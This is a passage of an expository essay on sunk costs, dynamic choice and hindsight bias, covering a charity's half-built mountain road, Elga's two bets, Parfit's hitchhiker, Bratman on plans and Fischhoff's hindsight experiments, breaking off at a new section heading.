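The choice of definition does not change what the trustees should do, but they have to look at the past. Another charity might have an identical half-built road and the same alternative, but no deaths. If *r* is greater than 1 for the first charity and zero for the second, the first should finish its road and the second should buy an ambulance. A trustee who took the textbook advice literally and refused to consider past losses could not estimate *r*.

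A trustee might vote to finish the road only because she would feel guilty if it stopped. Kauppinen separates such feelings from other reasons by imagining a pill that makes people forget. A trustee who would gladly take the pill and buy the ambulance wanted to avoid the guilt, while one who would still want to finish the road cares about what happens to the volunteers' work.

### War dead

Politicians make the same appeal to defend wars. *The ‘sunk-cost fallacy’*, a 2006 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, noted that President George W. Bush's reasons for staying in Iraq included the more than 2,600 Americans who had already died there.

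Kelly can say that a leader who would sacrifice many future lives to redeem past ones gives redemption too much weight. As wchoi11 explains, this would be a mistake about values, which is different from the sunk-cost fallacy. The answer is fair, but it leaves open how much weight redemption should get, and an obvious way of setting that weight has terrible results.

Suppose winning a war would save 20,000 lives, but each offensive kills 4,000 soldiers and the generals now know that it has only a one in ten chance of winning the war. The expected gain from another offensive is 0.1 × 20,000 = 2,000 lives, which is less than the 4,000 it would take, so they should stop. Now suppose victory would also redeem the soldiers who died earlier, and redeeming each death is worth half as much as saving a life. If *s* soldiers have died, the expected gain is 0.1 × (20,000 + *s*/2). Once *s* passes 40,000,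 this is greater than 4,000, and another offensive looks worthwhile. If it fails, another 4,000 soldiers are dead, which strengthens the argument for the next offensive. *80,000 Hours' Good generals let their soldiers die in vain*, an article from a careers charity, describes generals who fought on against the odds in this way and lost far more men than anyone could justify.

Limiting the value of redemption would stop the spiral. If redeeming the dead could never be worth more than 10,000 lives, the expected gain could never exceed 3,000 lives. Respect for the dead may itself set a limit, because people who gave their lives to protect others would probably not want thousands more to die so that their deaths would count for something.

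Past losses can even be a reason to stop. In *Moral Sunk Costs*, Lazar considers harm that people have already inflicted on others in pursuit of a good end. In his main example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. Pulling a lever may send it to a harmless stop. If it doesn't, the trolley kills one person on a side track and loops back towards the five, and another person takes the victim's place. Saving the five is worth one death but no more. Suppose you have pulled the lever once and killed somebody.

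On the Quota View, you have used up the permitted harm and must stop, even if the only remaining risk is that somebody loses a finger. On the Prospective View, the past death matters only as evidence about what will happen next, so if the odds are unchanged, you may pull the lever again, however many people you have already killed. Lazar finds both views unacceptable and proposes the Discount View, on which each failure weakens the reason to save the five, down to a minimum above zero.

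His view fits our intuitions about both cases, but it implies that other people's deaths weaken the five people's claim to be rescued. It is hard to see why they should, since the five have as much to live for after the tenth failure as they had before the first. Lazar also sets aside the possibility that past losses make success more urgent. In a war, both considerations may apply at once, because a government may want to redeem its soldiers' sacrifice when it has already killed more civilians than the cause could justify.

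### Hiding a lost bet

Doody begins by noting that past spending does not always make people feel they should carry on. Someone who bought a $100 opera ticket but would now prefer a night at home may feel they ought to go. But someone who rented an expensive raincoat for a camping trip feels no need to wear it in bright sunshine. In both cases the money is gone, and what it paid for may go unused.

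He explains the difference with the idea of *diachronic misfortune* ("diachronic" means "over time"). People suffer it when their choices lead to a result they like less than one they could have reached by choosing differently, either because they lost a bet or because they changed their minds. The ticket-holder can hide this by going to the opera, since nobody else can see that they would rather be at home, but the camper can't hide it because other people can see the weather.

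Doody's defence of honouring sunk costs can be put like this:

1. People have to choose whom to work with on little evidence, and they take a visible failure as a sign of poor judgement or unstable wishes.
2. As a result, people have come to want a history that others could read as a success, and they want it for its own sake.
3. Finishing a project can sometimes preserve such a history when abandoning it would not.

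So finishing it for this reason can be reasonable, unless something more important outweighs it.

He compares this desire to a taste for sweet things. People probably like sweetness because sugar gave their ancestors energy, but it is not unreasonable to enjoy a sweetener with no calories. The desire for a good history can therefore influence people even when nobody is watching. This distinguishes it from an ordinary concern for reputation, which the bygones rule already allows.

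If the charity leaves half a road on the mountain, everyone will see that its plan failed, but if it finishes, people will see a road it planned and built, and few will know that an ambulance would have saved one more person. This gives the trustees a reason to finish, but that reason concerns the charity's image, whereas the trustee who spoke up was thinking of the dead. Doody's account is also unlikely to explain the whole sunk-cost effect, because Olivola found that people respond to what strangers have spent, and a stranger's wasted money does not spoil anyone else's record.

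Doody considers the objection that he has changed the subject. If unused opera tickets exploded, people would have an excellent reason to use them, but that reason would have nothing to do with honouring sunk costs. He replies that the connection is much closer in his own case, because the spending itself makes staying at home a sign of failure. He also accepts that someone who only wants to make money should follow the textbook advice to ignore sunk costs.

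A more serious worry is that Doody is defending concealment. He claims that hiding a lost bet can be rational, but that does not make it honest or fair. In the opera example, this harms nobody. But donors and volunteers use the charity's record to decide whether to trust it with their money and their lives, and hiding failures deprives them of evidence they need. Doody argues that a community cooperates better if its members refuse to lie than if they lie whenever they think they can get away with it. The same argument supports being open about lost bets.

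Openness does expose the charity to blame, since observers often blame people for bad luck. The charity can reduce that blame by publishing the forecasts it relied on when it chose the road. Doody accepts that losing a bet does not suggest a mistake if everyone knows the bet was a good one, but he expects some people to hold the loss against the loser anyway.

### A life whose parts connect

Respect for the dead does not fully explain why it should matter whether a sacrifice achieved anything. Some philosophers explain it by appealing to what makes a life go well. They hold that a life's value depends partly on how its good and bad moments are connected, not just on their sum. Kauppinen credits David Velleman with bringing the idea of redemption into this debate in 1991, and names him among those who argue that present choices can change the significance of past events.

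Kauppinen gives the example of Jerry, a lawyer who was an alcoholic in his twenties. Two charities have offered him jobs, one helping immigrants and the other helping young people, many of whom have problems with drugs or alcohol. He would be equally happy and do equal good in either job. Kauppinen thinks that Jerry still has a reason to choose the job with young people, because what he learned in his worst years would then be of use to somebody. He would have this reason even if he took a pill that made him forget those years.

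The argument is about self-interest:

1. It is good for a person, in itself, when their efforts contribute to success in worthwhile aims.
2. What they do later can determine whether their earlier efforts contributed.
3. Their past belongs to the same life as their future, so they have reason to care how well it went.

So it can be in a person's interest to choose an option because it makes their past efforts count.

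Kauppinen agrees with economists that it is irrational to care about genuine sunk costs. But he counts an investment as sunk only if nothing the person can do, now or later, would significantly change its value for them. If you buy a $120 ticket to see a band and somebody then offers you a free ticket to see a better one, the $120 is sunk. Buying the first ticket took hardly any effort, so using it would achieve almost nothing for your past self. But years of work on a project are not sunk if the project can still succeed.

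Kauppinen's view allows much the same choices as Kelly's, but it requires more of the person choosing. Kauppinen holds that a preference between two options is rational only if the person has enough reason to think that they differ in some good or bad respect. The householder who wants to burn down his house to use his insurance does not meet this condition.

An engineer who has given nine years to the mountain road would therefore have a reason of her own to want it finished. But she would have to be rather self-absorbed to let that outweigh the extra life the ambulance would save. The dead volunteers are a harder case. If opening the road would make their lives better, the trustees could finish it for their sake. Kauppinen describes two students, Alex and Bert, who die before they hear the results of an entrance exam. Alex won a place and Bert failed, and Kauppinen thinks that Alex's life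 went better in one respect. But Alex succeeded while he was alive, whereas the road would open after the volunteers' deaths, so one can agree about Alex and still deny that anything can now benefit the dead.

In this account, past efforts can also count by serving a new purpose. When Jerry drank, he was not trying to become a better adviser to people with addictions. Kauppinen follows the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who observed that people adopt new aims that give a point to what they have already done. The charity could use its records of the rockfall to make other mountain roads safer. The volunteers' work would then have helped to save lives even if their own road never opened. People can easily abuse this idea by inventing a purpose for any failure, so it matters that Kauppinen requires a real contribution to a worthwhile aim.

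### A road that can open and a road that almost certainly cannot

So far the trustees have known that they can finish the road. Suppose instead that a new survey finds that the whole slope is moving. The chance that the road will ever open is now one in fifty, and the engineers expect another season's work to kill two more people.

In the original case, the trustees would be giving up one life to redeem four deaths, and reasonable people could disagree about whether they should. With the slope moving, the work redeems the deaths only if the road opens, so continuing is worth 0.02 × (20 + *r*) − 2. Even if the money had no other use, this is positive only if *r* is greater than 80, which means redeeming four deaths would have to matter more than saving 80 people. For continuing to be better than the ambulance, it would have to matter more than saving 1,130.

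| Defence | Road that can open | Road on the moving slope |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick | the tendency favours finishing | the tendency favours continuing just as strongly |
| Kelly | finish if redemption is worth more than one life | almost no reason to continue |
| Doody | some reason to finish | some reason to continue if the survey is secret, none if everyone knows |
| Kauppinen | those who worked on it have some reason to finish | stop, and use what the work taught |

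Nozick's defence does not distinguish between the two roads, because the tendency to honour past costs depends on what people have spent, not on their prospects. He could add an exception for hopeless projects, but he would need another argument to identify them.

Doody's defence distinguishes the cases only when outsiders can see the difference. If only the trustees have read the survey, continuing protects their image for another season, so the reason he describes favours sending more people up the mountain. He can reply that the likely deaths outweigh that reason, and they plainly do, but then the concern for a good record has not helped to identify the hopeless road.

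Kelly and Kauppinen can tell the roads apart because both care whether the past effort can still contribute to something good. The estimate of success is therefore very important, and the people who most want to redeem a sacrifice may judge it poorly. In Arkes and Blumer's aeroplane experiment, students with an unfinished project rated its chances of success higher than students who had spent nothing did. A trustee who makes the same error will overestimate both how many lives the road is likely to save and the chance of redeeming the volunteers' deaths. She should get the estimate from an engineer who did not know the volunteers and has never worked on the road.

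## Two bets and a hitchhiker: whether an earlier choice should limit a later one

The arguments for finishing the mountain road mostly depend on what people had already spent or suffered. But an earlier choice can seem to limit a later one even when it involved no loss. Someone who turns down a good offer in the morning may seem to have a reason to accept a different one in the afternoon, although refusing the first left her situation unchanged. Philosophers and economists study this with short, artificial puzzles.

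### Three ways to choose over time

Suppose Ana can have $50 in ten days or $100 in thirteen. People tend to value a reward more as it gets closer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains how this can reverse their preference between a small early reward and a larger later one. As a simple model, let a reward of *x* dollars that is *d* days away be worth *x*/(1 + *d*) to Ana. Today the $50 is worth 50/11, about 4.5, and the $100 is worth 100/14, about 7.1, so she prefers to wait for the $100. On the tenth day the $50 is worth 50 and the $100 is worth 100/4 = 25, so she prefers the $50.

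What she ends up with depends on how she makes decisions over time:

- A *myopic* chooser does what looks best at each step without considering what she will do later. Ana intends to wait, but takes the $50 on the tenth day.
- A *sophisticated* chooser predicts her later choices and plans around them. Ana foresees that she would take the $50, so she asks the payer today to cancel the early payment. If he won't, she expects to get only $50.
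- A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan at the start and keeps to it. Ana decides to wait and does so, even though she would rather have the $50 when the tenth day comes.

Nozick's concert-goer is sophisticated. He expects to be tempted to stay at home, so he buys a ticket. A resolute person would not need a ticket to make him go. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

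Resolute choice conflicts with a principle that the economist Peter Hammond made precise in the 1980s. Decision theorists call it *consequentialism*, though it is not the moral theory of that name. Bradley and Stefánsson define it in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* as the principle that a choice at any moment should depend only on what could happen later. Two people with the same preferences and the same possible futures should therefore choose alike, whatever they did before. This extends the bygones rule from past spending to the whole past.

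Hammond showed that people who follow the principle and always carry out their plans must choose by expected utility. Anyone whose preferences violate expected utility must therefore sometimes break a plan or let the past influence a choice.

The principle also makes long problems much easier to solve. A planner can find the best option at the last choice and then work backwards. This method, called dynamic programming, works only if the best way to finish doesn't depend on how one got there. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, points out that resolute choosers have to give up dynamic programming. He treats resolute choice as cooperation between a person's earlier and later selves, and proposes versions that a computer could still handle.

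### Elga's two bets

Many philosophers accept *imprecise probabilities*, which are ranges of probabilities used when the evidence does not fix a single number. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, shows why with the example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Someone asked how likely the next object is to be toothpaste might answer with the range 0.1 to 0.8 and think that choosing a single number within it would be arbitrary.

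Elga argues that perfectly rational people never have imprecise probabilities. Let H be the claim that the next object is toothpaste. Someone offers you two bets, one immediately after the other:

- Bet A: you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

You know in advance that both offers are coming, and you will learn nothing about H between them. You care only about money, and each dollar matters as much to you as the last. If you take both bets, you will win one and lose the other, so you are certain to gain $5.

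If *p* is the probability of H, bet A is worth 15(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 15 − 25*p*, and bet B is worth 15*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 25*p* − 10.

| Probability of H | Bet A | Bet B | Both bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5 | −7.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | −5 | 10 | 5 |

Someone with a single probability will take at least one bet, because A is worth taking whenever *p* is below 0.6 and B whenever *p* is above 0.4. But if your range runs from 0.1 to 0.8, some of your probabilities favour each bet and others count against it. It seems natural to let you take or refuse each bet in that case. Under this permissive rule, you may refuse A and then B, and end up with nothing although you knew all along that you could have had $5.

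Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this. He considers ways to forbid it without requiring an exact probability, and rejects them all. His conclusion still allows two rational people with the same evidence to have different probabilities, as long as each is exact.

### Ways to avoid losing the five dollars

One response is to accept the permissive rule and its result. The philosopher Isaac Levi did so because he thought a rational person need not rely on the same probability in both decisions. Another philosopher, Teddy Seidenfeld, recalled hearing that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at certain favourable odds. Seidenfeld replied that "cowards may be rational". Elga admits he has no further argument against this response and can only ask readers to picture someone who cares about nothing but money and knowingly passes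 up $5.

A person could instead keep the range but bet according to its midpoint. With a midpoint of 0.45, A is worth 3.75 and B is worth 1.25, so she takes both. But she must then put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. If her evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45 per cent, it is hard to see how it could support that exact price.

Refusing A might also narrow your range of probabilities. The refusal makes sense only if *p* is at least 0.6, so you would drop every lower probability after making it. B would then be worth at least 5, and you would take it. However, this approach treats your choices as evidence about things they have nothing to do with. Elga imagines someone so unsure about the weather that she could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket. She should not become confident of rain just because she picked the poncho.

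A third way is to let the first refusal restrict the second choice without changing any beliefs. Whenever you refuse bet A, you form a plan to take bet B, and then carry it out. This is a form of resolute choice, and Elga's objection applies to resolute choice in general. He describes Sally, who cares only about money and is very unsure whether it will rain. In one situation she refuses A and is then offered B. In another she is offered only B. Taking B would have the same consequences in both, and so would refusing it. Her beliefs about the rain are also the same. Elga concludes that it cannot be irrational to refuse B in one situation and rational in the other.

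Someone might reply that in one situation Sally would be breaking her plan. Elga answers that if she minds breaking plans, she cares about something other than money, which the example rules out. If she doesn't mind, he thinks "Don't break plans!" is no more plausible as a rule of rationality than "Don't break mirrors!"

A philosopher could also judge the two decisions together and say that each refusal is reasonable but refusing both is not. Elga answers that this still treats Sally differently in the two situations, because refusing B would complete an irrational pair in only one of them. The proposal also gives her no clear advice when B arrives, since refusing it would be reasonable in itself but would make her unreasonable overall. Bermúdez, in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, describes a general tension of this kind, in which making room for commitment brings decision theory's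 assessment of people's choices into conflict with the guidance it is supposed to give them.

Elga had overlooked a solution that needs no special rule about the past. As he explains in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Seidenfeld pressed a closely related point in a long correspondence, and the philosophers Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich showed the mistake independently. Suppose Sally judges each option by the lowest expected value that any probability in her range gives it, and thinks ahead:

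1. If she takes A, she will then choose between holding both bets, which is worth 5 for certain, and holding A alone, which might be worth −5. She will take B.
2. If she refuses A, she will then choose between holding B alone, which might be worth −7.5, and holding nothing. She will refuse B.
3. So taking A leads to 5 and refusing it leads to 0. She takes A, and then B.

Sally is a sophisticated chooser here, and she follows Hammond's principle throughout. If she has taken A, this affects her second choice only because she still holds the bet, which is part of her present situation. Refusing A leaves her with no such bet, so the refusal doesn't affect her second choice.

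A drawback of this cautious rule, as Elga notes, is that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. But it shows that the two bets alone do not prove that everyone needs exact probabilities. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga did not establish his case. The bets do show that people with imprecise probabilities can lose out if they judge each offer in isolation.

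### Options that nobody can rank

The same trouble arises without any uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kay, who compares a six-day beach holiday with her children and a two-month course in oil painting. She thinks neither is better, but she doesn't think they are equally good either. If they were, adding a day to the holiday would make it better than the course, and she doesn't think it would. Philosophers call such options *incommensurable*. Kay's preferences are incomplete, meaning they do not rank every pair of options.

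Suppose Kay has booked the seven-day holiday. A friend offers to swap it for a place on the course, and she agrees. Another friend then offers a six-day holiday in exchange for the course, and she agrees again. Each swap was reasonable by her own standards, but together they leave her with one less day at the beach.

A rule against taking any option worse than one you have already turned down would prevent this. Kay gave up the seven-day holiday, so she may not accept the six-day one. She can still take the painting course, without deciding how painting compares with the beach. The rule also deals with Elga's bets. If you refuse A, you turn down the chance to hold both bets. Ending up with neither would be worse than holding both, so you must take B. In both cases, what you turned down restricts what you may do now, which breaks Hammond's principle.

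The rule looks much less attractive in a case from the philosopher John Broome. God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Broome assumes that obeying God and saving Isaac are incommensurable, so Abraham may reasonably set out. At the foot of the mountain he considers turning back, which would be worse than never having set out because he has already damaged Isaac's trust in him. But saving Isaac and obeying God are still incommensurable, so it seems he may turn back.

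The rule forbids Abraham from turning back. When he set out, he turned down the option of staying at home with Isaac's trust intact, and turning back now would be worse than that, so he has to kill his son. If soldiers had dragged him to the mountain, damaging Isaac's trust just as badly, the rule would have let him go home. It is hard to believe that Isaac's life should depend on whether Abraham chose to make the journey.

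A defender of the rule could allow an exception for people who learn something new or whose values change. Abraham, for example, may have understood only at the mountain what he was about to do. The exception seems right, but people who waver between incommensurable options often feel that they have changed their minds. The defender therefore needs a way to tell a real change of values from the wavering that the rule is supposed to control.

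### The mother who will not toss again

The economist Mark Machina gives a more appealing example of the past limiting a present choice in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then argues that his mother should toss again, because she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat.

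If only the future counted, Benjamin would be right, because the mother has the same treat, children and coin as before. But she would then have to toss again after every result and would never give the treat to anyone. Machina thinks she can reasonably refuse, because Benjamin has already had his chance. A risk that someone has already borne may still matter to what should happen next. *Who Are I* (2021) reports Machina's observation that many discussions of inconsistency over time simply assume Hammond's principle. It adds that few experiments have studied how people's preferences change as events unfold.

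Bradley and Stefánsson explain why a second toss would be unfair. If the mother tosses again whenever Benjamin loses the first time, he has a ½ chance of winning on the first toss and a ½ × ½ chance of winning on the second, which gives him a ¾ chance overall and leaves Abigail with only ¼. By giving Abigail the treat now, the mother ensures that both children had equal chances.

They also consider a version in which the fairer option does slightly less good. An official can give a benefit to Robbie, or toss a coin to decide whether Bobbie or a third person gets a slightly smaller one. She thinks it fairer to toss the coin. Once it lands, though, giving Robbie the larger benefit would do slightly more good than giving the winner the smaller one. A myopic official would toss the coin and then ignore the result. A sophisticated one, expecting to ignore it, would not toss. Bradley and Stefánsson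 think both overlook that a fair chance is a benefit in itself, even for the person who loses, and that ignoring the result would take that benefit away. This gives the official a reason to follow the result, and because she can foresee this, she can rely on herself to do it.

Whether the mother breaks Hammond's principle depends on how we describe the outcomes. If an outcome is just "Abigail gets the treat", she uses the past to choose between identical futures. If it is "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss", the futures differ and her choice is consistent with the principle. As with redeeming past sacrifices, the principle rules out very little if outcomes are described broadly enough.

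Machina's example may also depend on an ordinary duty. Bradley and Stefánsson mention that Abigail may own the treat once she has won it, an explanation they think is compatible with their own. Her mother would then be taking something from her by tossing again. Someone who thinks that only the future matters can accept this, because Abigail's claim is a fact about the present.

A past risk doesn't always justify keeping to a plan. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or green in unknown proportions. Someone who dislikes unknown odds may prefer a bet on red to a bet on black because red has a known chance of one third. If she then learns that the ball drawn is not green, the chance of red could be anything from one third, if the other 60 balls are all black, to one, if they are all green. She no longer has the known odds that made her prefer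 red, so keeping to her original plan would mean ignoring what she has learnt. Unlike the mother, she doesn't owe anyone a fair chance.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Keeping to a plan is worth $5 in Elga's example, but it can save a life in a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in a desert when a driver stops. He is good at reading faces and will take you to the city only if he predicts that you will pay him $100 when you get there. You have no money with you. Nobody in the city could make you pay, and you will never see him again.

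*Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a page on the decision theory website Arbital, suggests valuing your life at $1,000,000. Let *q* be the probability that the driver correctly predicts whether you would pay, and suppose it is the same for people who would pay and people who would not. He then rescues you with probability *q* if you would pay and 1 − *q* if you would not.

- Someone who would pay can expect *q* × (1,000,000 − 100).
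- Someone who would refuse can expect (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000.

Being a payer is better if 999,900*q* is greater than 1,000,000(1 − *q*). This is true when *q* is above about 0.500025, so the driver only has to predict slightly better than chance.

| Chance that the driver is right | Someone who would pay | Someone who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 499,950 | 500,000 |
| 0.51 | 509,949 | 490,000 |
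| 0.9 | 899,910 | 100,000 |

But once you are in the city, paying gains you nothing, because the driver has already rescued you. While she is in the desert, a myopic hitchhiker cares only about getting into the car, and she will refuse to pay when she arrives. A driver who is good at reading faces can tell, so he leaves her behind. A sophisticated hitchhiker foresees that she will refuse, so she tries to bind herself, perhaps by giving the driver her watch until she pays. If she has nothing to give, she knows why the driver will leave her to die but can't prevent it. A resolute hitchhiker plans to pay and will carry out the plan. The driver can see this, so he takes her.

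Under the two best-known decision theories, a selfish hitchhiker should refuse to pay once she reaches the city. In causal decision theory, an act's value depends on its effects, and paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. In evidential decision theory, an act's value depends on how good the news of it would be. According to Arbital, the hitchhiker can already see that she is in the city, so paying would give her no further good news about being there.

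Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose an alternative that recommends paying. Their argument can be put in three steps:

1. The driver predicted your choice by working out how you make decisions.
2. You make the decision in the city in that same way, so what you decide there and what he predicted are not independent.
3. You should therefore choose as though you were settling both, and the best result for both is that you pay.

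This argument applies only if the prediction depends on how you decide. Suppose the driver predicts from people's accents, because he has noticed that people from a certain region usually pay. Payers will still survive more often than refusers, and the table will look the same. But deciding to pay can't change your accent, so the argument gives you no reason to pay.

The argument for refusing to pay starts from the fact that you are already safe. Suppose 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers get lost in the desert, and the driver's predictions are right 51 per cent of the time. He rescues 510 payers and 490 refusers. Every refuser in the city is $100 richer than she would have been if she had paid. It was useful to be the kind of person who pays, but that does not make the payment itself useful. Steele's criticism of Nozick relied on the same distinction.

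A defender of paying can point out that 510 refusers died in the desert, compared with 490 payers. With a driver who is right 90 per cent of the time, 900 refusers die and only 100 payers do. Someone who thinks rationality should help people get what they want will be suspicious of a theory whose followers die so often. A defender of refusing can reply that the driver rewards people for being willing to act irrationally, so we should expect rational people to do badly. Both sides can agree on the numbers and still disagree about whether the hitchhiker in the city should evaluate a single payment or the way of deciding that leads to it.

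Most real hitchhikers would have better reasons to pay, because they would have given the driver their word and would be grateful to him. These reasons still apply in the city, so someone who values honesty for its own sake can follow Hammond's principle and pay. The puzzle leaves these reasons out to isolate the problem of getting others to trust what you will do later. A borrower has this problem, and so does a company that pledges to stop its work if the work becomes dangerous.

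### Plans and the present moment

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that plans can guide later choices without always binding them. People have little time to think, and they have to coordinate with others and with their own future actions. Someone who kept reopening every decision would waste a lot of time and be hard to work with. So it is reasonable not to reconsider a plan unless something important changes.

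Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows another use for plans. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always prefers to move up. At the highest settings he would be in agony and would gladly return all the money to be back at 0. He will end up in agony if he judges each week by itself, but if he decides in advance to stop at setting 50 and does so, he keeps $500,000 and avoids severe pain.

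Bratman does not support resolute choice in every case. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he adapts J. J. C. Smart's objection to following moral rules blindly. If a plan is valuable because it helps you get what you want, it seems strange to follow it when you can see that breaking it would serve you better. DeHelian and McClennen replied the following year. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Bratman proposed a test, which is roughly whether you will be glad at the end that you kept to the plan. The self-torturer will probably be glad that he stopped. The hitchhiker will be glad that she was someone who would pay, but she may also see that paying the $100 achieved nothing, so a philosopher who takes plans seriously can still advise her not to pay.

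Brian Hedden, in *Reasons Without Persons* (2015), and Sarah Moss, in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy* (2015), argue that rationality concerns only the present moment. On their view, the rational choice depends on your current beliefs and desires, and your earlier beliefs and choices matter only through the traces they leave, such as memories and evidence.

Hedden supports this with puzzles about personal identity. In one, a machine destroys Sally after she refuses bet A and creates two exact copies of her in different rooms. Each copy remembers the refusal and is offered bet B. If the refusal binds only Sally, each copy has to work out whether she is the same person as Sally before she can decide about a bet on the weather. Hedden thinks rational choice should not depend on the answers to such questions.

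A related argument concerns what a person can control. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a blog post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, compares someone making a series of choices to a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, so both betray, although both would do better if they both cooperated. Neither player can bring about that better result alone. Similarly, Sally at the second bet controls only that bet and can't go back and take the first one.

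People who hold the present-moment view have to accept that someone can knowingly lose $5 through two choices without being irrational at any point. Moss makes this easier to accept in *Credal Dilemmas* (2015) by comparing imprecise probabilities with moral dilemmas. Someone torn between two duties may act on one of them and later change her mind, and we don't always think her irrational. The comparison is less convincing for Sally, who expected both offers and learnt nothing between them, than for someone who has really changed her mind. On the present-moment view, the self-torturer's earlier plan to stop at setting 50 also gives him no reason to stop there, and the selfish hitchhiker dies if she can't bind herself.

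These philosophers can still give useful advice, because people can use foresight in the present. They can tell Sally to predict her response to B before she refuses A. They can tell the hitchhiker to look for something to leave with the driver. They can even accept that a plan matters while the person still intends to carry it out, since an intention is a present state. The two sides would then disagree mainly about someone who has forgotten her plan or no longer cares about it.

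If plans bind, two people with identical beliefs, desires and futures may have to choose differently because of something one of them did earlier. Bratman's practical reasons do not help with Sally, because reconsidering costs her nothing and nobody depends on her. Those reasons apply to people who get tired and have to work with others, so they can justify keeping to plans in ordinary life, but they do not show that a perfectly rational agent would do so. Defenders of binding plans also have to explain when new information or a change of values releases someone from a plan. Release must be easy enough that Abraham does not have to go up the mountain, but difficult enough that the driver has a reason to trust the hitchhiker.

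## The surgeon and Gauguin: judging a decision by how it turned out

Philosophers judge Sally's bets and the hitchhiker's payment by how each of them decides. Outside such puzzles, people usually judge a decision after seeing its result. A surgeon whose patient dies has to answer questions that nobody would have asked if he had lived, even if her reasons for operating were equally good either way. A bad result is sometimes a fair reason to doubt a decision, but people count it against the decision even when they learn nothing new from it. The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued that only success could justify some choices.

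### What people think they would have known

In *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975; reprinted as Fischhoff, 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported three experiments on how learning an outcome changes people's view of how likely it was. In the first, students in Israel read 150-word accounts of events they were unlikely to know about. One account described a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The possible endings were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Some students read only the account. Others also read a sentence stating how the war had ended, but Fischhoff gave different groups different endings, so most of the endings were false. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

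Students who had not read an ending gave the British a 34 per cent chance of winning, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57 per cent. Students without an ending gave the Gurkhas a 21 per cent chance, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave them 38 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in all of them the people who had read of an outcome thought it had been more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

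The ending also affected which facts students considered important. According to the account, British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those who thought the Gurkhas had won.

Revising a probability after learning what happened is not always a mistake. Fischhoff and Beyth describe an urn with unknown proportions of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour. If the fifth is blue, it is right to think blue more likely than before. The students may similarly have learnt something about colonial wars from the ending.

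Fischhoff's other two experiments weaken this explanation. In one, he asked students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher, on average, than students who did not know it. In the other, students who knew an ending had to guess the answers of students who did not, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. As well as learning something from the outcome, the students believed that they and others would have seen it coming. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*, the tendency, once we know an outcome, to overestimate how foreseeable it was.

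People also misremember predictions they actually made. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower probabilities to events they thought had not.

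Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person who knows the outcome has about a 66% chance of rating it as more likely than a random person who doesn't know it. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, a preprint, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil. Combining all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12, with a reported confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.37. These numbers need checking because the interval is oddly lopsided around 0.12.

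A public list of replications of Fischhoff's study includes another failed replication, by Pinto (2024). Like the Brazilian preprint, Pinto's study looked at symptoms of depression, and it describes its main result in almost the same words, so the two may not be independent. The failures suggest that the bias is weak or absent in some groups when people read about unfamiliar events. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that later studies have found the bias in a wide variety of experiments and real settings.

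The bias may be partly a side effect of learning. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, people estimated the sugar content of foods, learnt some of the true values and then tried to recall their first estimates. Hindsight bias occurred together with better estimates for new foods. People whose understanding has improved may find it hard to remember knowing less. If so, learning from the past can also make them judge those who acted in it unfairly.

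### The same operation, with two results

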